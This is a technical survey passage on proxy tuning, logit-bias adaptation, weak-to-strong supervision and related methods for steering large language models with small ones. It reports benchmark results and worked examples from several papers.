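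Commercial providers typically return log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, according to *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, published in November 2025. That can be enough when the answer is one word from a short list, as when Liu and colleagues steered the closed model GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. In free text, the shift may favour a token outside the top five, and the program can't compute the sum for that token without its logit. Converting the model to bytes wouldn't help, since that also requires the probabilities of all tokens.

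Some interfaces have a control called logit bias. The user sends a list of tokens with a number for each, and the provider adds those numbers to the model's logits at every step. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites documentation of this control from OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Fireworks AI, consulted in May 2026. Providers change their interfaces and may restrict such controls to certain models, so users may need to check the current documentation for their model.

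### One fixed bias for each token

Cohen and colleagues use this control as a much simpler substitute for proxy tuning. They replace the shift, which changes with the text, with a fixed list δ that holds one number per token:

softmax(z + δ)

The method uses a fixed list of logit corrections, so it needs no small models. It is based on the theory of tuning as reward maximisation, in which the ideal correction to a token's logit depends on how good the answers are that follow that token. A fixed list can match the ideal corrections only if they are the same at every position in every text, apart from a constant added to every logit, which the softmax cancels. That is roughly plausible for formatting and for ending an answer, but not for the digits of a calculation.

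To estimate the list for accuracy on problems with checkable answers:

1. The large model answers many training problems, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The program picks random positions in each answer and notes the token there and the probability the model gave it.
3. For each token, it adds up 1 divided by that probability over the positions in correct answers, and divides the sum by the total number of positions.
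4. It adds a small constant to keep rare tokens from getting extreme values. The logarithm of the result, shifted so that the list averages zero, is the token's bias.

Suppose two tokens each appear at ten of 100 positions, always with a probability of 0.1. Six of the first token's positions are in correct answers, but only three of the second's. The results are 0.6 and 0.3, so ignoring the small constant, the biases differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. This doubles the odds of the first token against the second wherever either could come next.

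With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the bias raised accuracy on MATH from 30.3% to 33.1%. Accuracy on GPQA's science questions rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the gain was three more correct answers. The baselines also look low. The model solved 33.9% of GSM problems in this experiment, while the untuned version solved 55.3% in Hayase and colleagues' test, which included five worked examples in the prompt. Much of the room for improvement may therefore have been in how the model formatted its answers.

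A second list, which rewarded brevity, shortened the same model's MATH answers from an average of 941 tokens to 864, while training with LoRA shortened them to 466. Cohen and colleagues don't present the bias as a replacement for such tuning. They applied it to open models on their own software, so they did not test whether a commercial interface would accept biases for the whole vocabulary.

### Including the large model in the expert's training

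In standard proxy tuning, the expert trains alone and meets the large model only when the system is in use. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, argue that this mismatch wastes some of the method's potential. Their method, consistent proxy tuning, trains the expert to minimise the loss of the combination:

loss of softmax(z⁺ + γ(z − z⁻)) on the correct answer

Only the expert's parameters change during training. As before, γ is the large model's weight, and when γ = 0 this is ordinary training of the expert.

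In the earlier example, the large model favours a wrong token by 3 logits and the expert favours the right one by 2. In ordinary training, the expert's loss here is only 0.13, so training does little to increase its lead. But the combination gets the token wrong, with a loss of 1.31, so consistent training keeps increasing the expert's lead until it is well above 3. Where the large model is already right, the loss is small and the expert hardly needs to change.

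This also explains why γ should be about the same in training and in use. An expert trained with a small γ has learned to correct only a fraction of the large model's errors, so a large γ in use brings back errors it can't overcome. An expert trained with a large γ has left much of the work to the large model and loses that help if γ is then reduced. He and colleagues varied both values on the science questions of ARC-Challenge:

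| γ in training | γ in use | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 32.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 39.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 55.9 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 57.9 |

The two values don't have to match exactly, and matching them isn't enough by itself. Average accuracy across ARC-Challenge and two image classification datasets was 70.4% with both values at 0.2 and 74.4% with both at 1.0. He et al. suggest 1.2 for both.

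The main experiment on consistent proxy tuning used Llama 2 7B to steer Llama 2 13B on six tasks, including trivia, common-sense questions and sorting news by subject, with γ = 1. The average score was 54.9% for the untuned 13B model, 70.6% for standard proxy tuning, 73.0% for consistent proxy tuning and 76.5% for the 13B model tuned with LoRA. Standard proxy tuning therefore closed 73% of the gap between the untuned and LoRA-tuned 13B models, and consistent proxy tuning closed 84%. The 7B model tuned with LoRA also scored 70.6% alone, so adding the 13B model through standard proxy tuning did not raise the average score.

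Zhang and colleagues had a similar aim when they retrained their reasoning expert on pairs of solutions, though the gain was only one point. Consistent training is more direct, but it requires the large model's logits on the whole training set. These can be computed once and stored, because the large model doesn't change. With a closed model, each example still requires at least one paid request.

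### A cheap stand-in for the large model

*Advanced Black-Box Tuning* reduces the number of requests by predicting most of the large model's logits instead of asking for them.

1. The small untuned model processes every training example. A program keeps only examples that differ clearly from one another, both in content and in the small model's logits. This usually leaves about 1% of the data.
2. The large model supplies its logits for these examples.
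3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process learns to predict the large model's logits for the rest. It bases each prediction mostly on similar examples, and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
4. The expert trains as in consistent proxy tuning, with the predictions in place of the large model's logits. For the most uncertain 1% or so, the program asks the large model after all.

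The paper tested this on 11 tasks with four pairs of models. In one pair, Mistral 7B v0.1 steered a later version of the same size. In the other three, a smaller model steered a larger one.

| Average accuracy (%) | Llama 2, 7B + 13B | Mistral, 7B + 7B | Qwen3, 8B + 14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14B + 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone, fully tuned | 85.3 | 87.5 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Standard proxy tuning | 84.9 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
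| Consistent proxy tuning | 86.4 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| With the stand-in | 86.9 | 87.2 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
| Large model, fully tuned | 88.6 | 90.4 | 92.6 | 94.1 |

The stand-in matched consistent proxy tuning with 1.4% to 1.6% as many requests. Standard proxy tuning did worse than the small tuned model in all four columns. The two improved methods did better than the small tuned model in three columns, but by at most two points.

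The stand-in probably doesn't succeed by imitating the large model well. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the method still performed well when the Gaussian process was fitted to the large model's logits for only two of 8,551 examples. The paper suggests that errors in the predictions may even help, by keeping the expert from overfitting. All 11 tasks have short, fixed answers such as "Yes" or "B", so there are few logits to predict. Long answers would require predictions over the whole vocabulary at every position.

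The saving also applies only to training, because the large model must still supply logits for every answer afterward. The paper reports a test with Qwen-Plus, a closed model from Alibaba whose interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens. The task was to decide whether one passage implies another. "Yes" and "no" were nearly always both among those five tokens, and training the stand-in took 31 requests.

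Qwen-Plus alone answered 90.9% of 275 questions correctly. Adding a 14-billion-parameter expert raised this to 93.5%, a gain of seven questions. The expert alone scored 92.4%, only three questions fewer than the combination, and the user could run it without paying Alibaba. Adding a 1.7- or 4-billion-parameter expert to Qwen-Plus gained only one question.

### Running time and memory

Fan and colleagues timed standard proxy tuning against direct tuning of Llama 2 13B on one H100 graphics processor:

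| Method | Training on 1,000 examples | Answering 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full tuning of the 13B model | 1,176 s | 60 s |
| LoRA tuning of the 13B model | 836 s | 60 s |
| Proxy tuning with a 7B pair | 588 s | 158 s |
| Proxy tuning with a 1.1B pair | 128 s | 142 s |

The 7B expert trained in half the time that full tuning of the 13B model took, but the combination then took 2.6 times as long to answer. Choosing a new α at every token, as dynamic logits fusion does, added only eight seconds. Answering was almost as slow with the 1.1B pair, even though its two models together have only a sixth as many parameters as the 13B model. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from coordinating three models, and better software could probably reduce it.

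Proxy tuning's saving in training time is soon cancelled by slower answers. Compared with LoRA, a 7B pair saves about 0.25 seconds for each training example processed but takes an extra 0.1 seconds for each answer, so the saving is gone after about 2.5 answers per training example. Compared with full tuning, it is gone after six answers per training example.

All three models must also stay in memory. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 13B takes up 26 gigabytes and the two 7B models take up another 28. A 70B model takes up 140 gigabytes, so the same two small models add only a fifth.

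Mitchell and colleagues recover much of the lost time with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. Checking is faster than writing because a model can process a whole block of existing text in one pass, while it has to write new tokens one after another. In proxy tuning, the expert is a natural choice to write the draft:

1. The expert writes a block of, say, eight tokens by itself.
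2. The large model and the anti-expert each process the block in a single pass.
3. The program now has all three models' logits at each position, so it applies the proxy tuning formula and picks a token from the result.
4. It keeps the draft up to the first position where this token differs from the expert's. If the very first one differs, it uses the formula's token. The expert then drafts a new block.

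Drafting doesn't change the final text. It saves time because the expert and the combination agree at most positions. When a 7B pair steered Llama 2 70B on questions from the Reddit forum, drafting raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second. Blocks of eight tokens worked best. With blocks of 16, the speed fell to 14.2, presumably because the program discarded more of each draft.

Proxy tuning with drafting was faster than the 70B model alone, which generated 9.3 tokens per second. But a directly tuned 70B model could also use a small drafting model, so this doesn't make proxy tuning the faster choice.

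### When low-rank tuning is the better choice

LoRA is usually the better choice for someone who has the large model's weights, enough memory to train it and many questions to answer. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, LoRA outperformed proxy tuning with a 7B pair on all four tasks where they trained both. LoRA averaged 45.3%, compared with 40.3% for standard proxy tuning and 42.2% for proxy tuning with dynamic weights. In He and colleagues' experiment, LoRA was 3.5 points ahead of consistent proxy tuning. A model tuned with LoRA also runs at its normal speed.

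*Advanced Black-Box Tuning* reports the opposite for three of its four pairs. With Qwen3, for example, the stand-in method scored 92.1% and LoRA scored 89.7%. But the LoRA settings may have been poor. On two of the 11 tasks, LoRA made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 worse than it was before tuning, while full tuning improved it.

Proxy tuning makes more sense when the hardware can run the large model but not train it, or when someone else has already published a suitable small tuned model. The untuned version of that small model must also be available. The same pair of small models can steer several large models without further training, which helps in comparing them before tuning one. Proxy tuning is harder to use with closed models, which often can't be tuned directly, because an owner who withholds the weights usually also withholds the full logits.

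## Is proxy tuning a form of weak-to-strong supervision?

Proxy tuning counts as weak-to-strong supervision in the broad sense whenever a small expert improves a large model that was already better at the task. But research on weak-to-strong supervision is mostly about whether a strong model can learn well from a supervisor that makes mistakes, while experiments on proxy tuning mostly test whether the effect of good training carries over from a small model to a large one.

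### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The research began with a problem OpenAI expected to face with future AI systems. Developers steer models by asking people to rate responses and rewarding the kinds they rate highly. This works only while people can tell good responses from bad ones. If a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably check whether it was safe to run or did what the user wanted. People would then be weak supervisors of a stronger model.

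Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by putting a small model in the place of the human:

1. They tuned a small model on correct answers to a task. This model was the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. For comparison, they tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score was the ceiling.

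They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues hoped that a large pretrained model would do more than copy its weak supervisor, because it may already be able to do the task. If so, the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of the model's abilities to use, and flawed labels may be good enough for that.

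The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language classification tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This task is the closest of the three to how developers steer chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that human supervision alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

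Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, though larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. One remedy was to reward the student for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It helped little or did harm when the models were similar in size.

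Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may be easier than the real problem of supervising superhuman models. Human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than small models' errors are for today's large models, because the future model will have been trained on a great deal of human writing. Superhuman performance may also be harder to draw out, because the pretraining text contains no examples of it, whereas it contains many of people doing the tasks in their experiments well.

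### Later work on weak labels

Much of the research since then has tried to explain when the student can outperform its supervisor. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of large language models. Early checkpoints could not outperform a weak supervisor, but the ability emerged abruptly as pretraining progressed. This supports the idea that the supervisor's labels draw out what the student has already learned. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the student improves at first and then levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

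*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise derives bounds on the student's error that depend on how well the supervisor generalises and how well calibrated it is. It also advises against training the student for too long, because it will start to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Too many weak labels can have the same effect. In the simplified models of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student does best with an intermediate number of them, and its advantage over the supervisor disappears if the number keeps growing.

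A more practical approach is to discard the bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict, from the weak model's hidden states, whether each of that model's labels is correct. The student learns only from the labels predicted to be correct. The paper describes the result as near-lossless. Each student can then supervise the next, which brings further gains.

### Weak experts that improve strong models

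In some cases, proxy tuning has also used a weak model to improve a stronger one. Liu and colleagues present their test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as an example of weak-to-strong generalisation. GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and the test consisted of multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. They made the expert by further training Llama 2 7B on ten articles retrieved for each question, and used the original Llama 2 7B as the anti-expert.

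| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (anti-expert) | 28.4 |
| Llama 2 7B trained on the articles (expert) | 37.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-3.5 with the shift | 56.5 |

The expert was much worse than GPT-3.5, yet its shift added about 80 correct answers in a test of roughly 3,500 questions. The gain is statistically significant, but the conditions were favourable. Liu and colleagues trained the expert on articles they had looked up for the test questions, so its training text was far more relevant than an ordinary collection of recent news would have been. They call it an "oracle" expert and say they chose this approach to save computation.

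The mechanism also seems different from the one Burns and colleagues had in mind. Their weak supervisor draws out abilities the student already has, whereas this expert, though weaker than GPT-3.5, was trained on text about events after GPT-3.5's training data ended.

A few of the reasoning experiments are closer to drawing out an ability the large model already has. On doctoral-level science questions, for instance, Zhang and colleagues' small expert improved a larger model that already outperformed it, presumably by passing on a way of reasoning rather than new facts.

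In the main Llama 2 experiments, by contrast, the small expert outscored the untuned large model, so it was "weak" only in size. The performance gap recovered is still useful because it is measured from the expert's score, not the untuned large model's. With the 70-billion-parameter model and experts tuned for a single task, it was 95% on TriviaQA and 49% on GSM. For code, it was 9% on CodexEval and −21% on DS-1000, where the expert alone outscored the proxy-tuned model.

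### Weak-to-strong search

A pair of small models can also guide a large model without changing its logits. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the large model write several candidate passages and uses the pair to choose among them. The search has three settings: the number of partial responses to keep (W), the number of continuations to try for each (K) and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

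1. The large model samples K continuations of L tokens for each of the W partial responses.
2. The expert and the anti-expert read all W × K results. The score of each is the expert's log-probability for the whole text so far minus the anti-expert's.
3. The program keeps the W texts with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It repeats these steps until the responses are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

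With W = 2 and K = 2, each round has four candidates. If their scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, the program continues from the first two, even if both extend the same partial response.

The score is the small pair's implicit reward, the same quantity that justifies proxy tuning. But here the large model generates all the text, and the small models only rank its outputs. The models therefore don't need a shared vocabulary, and the method works with closed models that return only text. In proxy tuning, a large shift from the small pair can also force in a token that the large model would almost never choose, which can't happen here.

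Zhou and colleagues tested the search on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. The score is how often GPT-4 Turbo picks a response over its own, after a correction for length. In one of the small pairs, the expert was Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and the anti-expert was the same model before its last stage of tuning, which used preferences between responses. Alone, the expert scored 13.2% and the anti-expert 7.5%. The comparison includes logit arithmetic, which is proxy tuning with the best of four shift weights between 0.67 and 4, and best-of-N sampling, in which the small pair picks one of several complete responses.

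| Win rate with Zephyr's guidance (%) | Unsteered | Logit arithmetic | Best-of-N | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | – | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | – | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | – | 19.6 | 20.1 |

(Logit arithmetic was possible only for Llama 2, which shares the small models' vocabulary.)

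The search improved all five models, including four that were already better than Zephyr. A second pair, based on Tulu 2, raised Llama 3 70B to 39.1%, even though the Tulu expert scored 9.5% alone. Part of the improvement comes from extra computation, because the large model wrote four to 16 candidates at a time. With the same budget, best-of-N sampling achieved more than half of the search's gain for Llama 3 70B with Zephyr, and nearly all of it for GPT-3.5.

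Logit arithmetic, however, lowered both Llama 2 scores with Zephyr and hardly changed them with Tulu. Zhou and colleagues suggest that adjusting single tokens is enough for simple changes of style, but not for improvements that depend on longer stretches of text. Their other experiments fit this explanation. Logit arithmetic with a well-chosen α was the best method for making film reviews more positive, where replacing "hate" with "love" makes a large difference, but the search was clearly better for summaries.

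However, the ranking of the methods depends partly on the judge. For Llama 2 70B with Tulu's guidance, two automatic reward models scored logit arithmetic slightly higher than the search. A weak pair may therefore be able to steer a strong model's tokens, and not only rank its text.

A weak model can also guide a strong one by writing part of the reasoning. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small "teacher" and a larger model take turns extending the same chain of thought, and the larger model gives the final answer. The teacher learns by reinforcement while taking turns with a frozen copy of its original self, so it is rewarded for helping a partner reach the right answer. On mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 96.9% alone, 96.1% with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained this way and 89.8% with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

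Results were better at a larger scale. A teacher with 276 billion parameters raised the accuracy of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 on visual puzzles by 11.5 points, though the two models had not been trained together. Some of that gain may come from the test procedure, which prompted the combined system for an answer when its reasoning ran too long but did not do the same when Kimi was tested on its own.

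### Labels and shifts

The student in Burns and colleagues' experiment is trained on thousands of labels, so if the supervisor mislabels one example but gets most similar ones right, the student can learn the general pattern and ignore the exception. Proxy tuning doesn't train the large model. It applies the shift at each position separately, so a wrong shift can't later average out against right ones. But because the large model's weights stay fixed, it can't gradually overfit to the expert's mistakes, and removing the shift restores the original model exactly.

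The signals also differ. Weak-to-strong supervision uses the supervisor's answers as labels, while proxy tuning uses the difference between a small model's logits before and after tuning. A human supervisor has no earlier version to subtract, so using human judgments in proxy tuning would require tuning a small model on them first. Any systematic mistakes in the judgments would then become part of the shift.

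The quality of the training data therefore matters. Burns and colleagues also tuned their supervisors on correct answers, but they gave the student only the supervisors' labels, including the errors. In proxy tuning, good data affects the large model more directly. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used experts that had learned from human feedback, correct worked solutions or a much stronger model. An expert tuned on flawed answers would correspond to an unreliable judge, but Liu and colleagues didn't test such an expert.

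### Which errors cancel

An example shows how the subtraction affects different kinds of error. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and define a model's lead as its logit for the right answer minus its logit for the wrong one. A model with a negative lead assigns the wrong answer a higher probability. With α = 1, the combined lead is the large model's lead plus the expert's minus the anti-expert's.

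| Case | Anti-expert | Expert | Shift | Large model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning left an error unchanged | −2 | −2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Tuning reduced an error | −3 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Tuning introduced an error; large model unsure | 0 | −2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Tuning introduced an error; large model confident | 0 | −2 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Tuning weakened a correct preference | +3 | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

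When tuning leaves an error unchanged, both small models make it equally strongly, so it cancels and the combination keeps the large model's correct answer. A student trained on the expert's labels would be given the wrong answer here. When tuning reduces an error without removing it, the combination gets the right answer even though all three models rank the wrong one higher, because the shift from tuning favours the right answer.

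Errors that the expert learned during tuning pass to the large model at full strength, because the anti-expert doesn't share them and so can't cancel them. The last row of the table shows that an expert can also do harm while answering correctly. Tuning lowered the small model's confidence in the right answer, and the same change is enough to make the large model choose the wrong one. The arithmetic transfers harmful changes in behaviour as readily as useful ones.

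If the large model is confident enough in the right answer, a bad shift won't change the result. When the large model favours the right answer by m and the shift favours the wrong one by d, the combination stays right as long as m is greater than α × d, so a smaller α gives more protection. In the example where tuning introduced an error, the combination stays right for any α below 1.5 with the confident large model, but only for α below 0.5 with the unsure one.

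But a smaller α also weakens useful corrections. In the case where tuning reduced an error, the combination becomes right only if α is above 0.5. No single value allows that correction and also prevents the new error in the unsure model's output, because the two shifts are equally large and α scales them the same way whether they are right or wrong.

Like a low α, the confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to training lets the strong model's own prediction prevail where the model is confident. Both can therefore preserve the strong model's confident mistakes.

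### Training the large model on the shift

Proxy tuning and weak-to-strong training meet in methods that use the shift as a training signal. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train the large model so that its own log-probabilities change in proportion to the small model's. Apart from a constant factor, the loss they minimise is

average of (1/n) × [ln(q(y | x) / p(y | x)) − α ln(p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x))]²

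Here q is the large model in training, p is the same model before training, p⁺ and p⁻ are the expert and the anti-expert, and n is the length of the response y. If tuning raised the small model's log-probability for a response by 3 and α = 2, the loss for that response is zero when the large model's log-probability has risen by 6.

The training needs only one response per prompt, and the response doesn't have to be good, because the signal comes from how the small model's probability for it changed. After training, the large model runs alone at its normal speed.

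In the main test, Zhu and colleagues took the shift from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that they had tuned by DPO on pairs of better and worse responses. They used the shift to train the 7-billion-parameter model, and compared the result with tuning that model directly by DPO. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, is a benchmark on which another model judges the responses.

| Win rate (%) | 1.5B before DPO | 1.5B after DPO | 7B before | 7B tuned by DPO | 7B trained on the shift |
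|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 5.3 | 8.9 | 30.7 | 32.1 | 47.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 2.4 | 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |

The small model gained 1.6 points on Arena-Hard, and its shift raised the large model's score by nearly 10 points. The large model's average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same or rose slightly, so it didn't lose its other abilities.

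Zhu and colleagues call this effect amplification but do not explain it. It may come partly from the strength of the shift. In a separate dialogue experiment, they got better results with α above 1 and chose α = 10 for the comparison with DPO. They also found DPO hard to tune for the large model, so the DPO baseline may be weaker than it could have been.

Two other results make it harder to attribute the gain to what the small model learned. DPO did not improve a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, but training the 7-billion model on the small model's shift still raised the larger model's Arena-Hard score to 45.0%. Zhu and colleagues also trained the pretrained 7-billion model on the difference between the pretrained and instruction-tuned 1.5-billion models, and its score rose only from 7.7% to 9.3%, although that kind of pair worked very well for Liu and colleagues in proxy tuning. Training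 on the shift is evidently not equivalent to making proxy tuning permanent, perhaps because the large model learns from the shift only on the responses in the training set.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains the large model on its own responses rather than fixed ones. The small pair's shift at each token serves as the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution has the same form as proxy tuning applied to whole responses, with α equal to one divided by the strength of the penalty.

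Their experiments directly compare imitating a weak model with learning from its shift. The expert was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Reinforcement learning had raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 28.5% to 51.3%. The student had 7 billion parameters and was already better than the expert.

| Training of the 7B student | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
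| Imitating the expert's probabilities | about 50 |
| Learning from the shift | 63.1 |

Imitation lowered the student's performance to roughly the expert's level, while the shift raised it well above both starting points. The same shift improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 72.5% to 77.6%. These results support the argument about cancelling errors, but they aren't evidence about unreliable judges, because the small model's rewards in reinforcement learning were based on a program's checks of its answers.

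How much a shift helps depends on how the expert and anti-expert differ. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the differences between the expert and anti-expert in nine pairs. When the expert had received training for the task that the anti-expert lacked, the large model improved by between 10 and 32 points. When the two differed only in size, it improved much less, even though the larger one was better at the task. Wu and colleagues also found that a shift that helps one large model can fail with another, and that choosing a different anti-expert sometimes helps.

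### Mixing in a weaker model during training

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, use a weak model's logits for a different purpose. Their weak model is an earlier version of the strong one, which would make it the anti-expert in proxy tuning. But they add its logits instead of subtracting them, and only during training:

λ × (strong model's logits) + (1 − λ) × (weak model's logits)

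The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts both models so that this mixture gives the correct token a high probability. Afterwards, the developers discard the weak model and use the strong one alone.

Mixing in the weak model makes the training task harder, which helps the strong model learn. Suppose the strong model's logit for the right token is 2 higher than for a wrong one, so the wrong token has a probability of only 12%. The gradient that lowers a wrong token's logit is proportional to that token's probability, so ordinary training has little more to correct. If the weak model's logit is 1 higher for the wrong token, an equal mixture of the logits puts the right token ahead by only 0.5, and the wrong token's probability rises to 38%. The strong model receives half of the resulting gradient, which is still about 1.6 times as large as before. It learns a larger lead for the right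 token to offset the weak model's errors, and it keeps that lead when the weak model is removed.

This resembles consistent proxy tuning, in which an expert is trained as part of the combination and learns to correct the large model's errors. It isn't weak-to-strong supervision in the sense of Burns and colleagues, because the training target is always the correct token and the strong model never learns from the weak model's answers.

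Chen and colleagues compared the method with ordinary tuning for the same number of passes through the data. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 64.2% with ordinary tuning and 69.1% with the method, and an 8-billion-parameter one averaged 66.9% and 72.8%. Besides mixing logits, the full method selects training examples on which the weak and strong models differ in confidence. On three of the benchmarks, the 4-billion model averaged 54.4% with ordinary tuning, 56.3% with the selection alone, 58.2% with the mixed logits alone and 59.9% with both. The mixing seems to contribute more than the selection, though each figure comes from a single training run.
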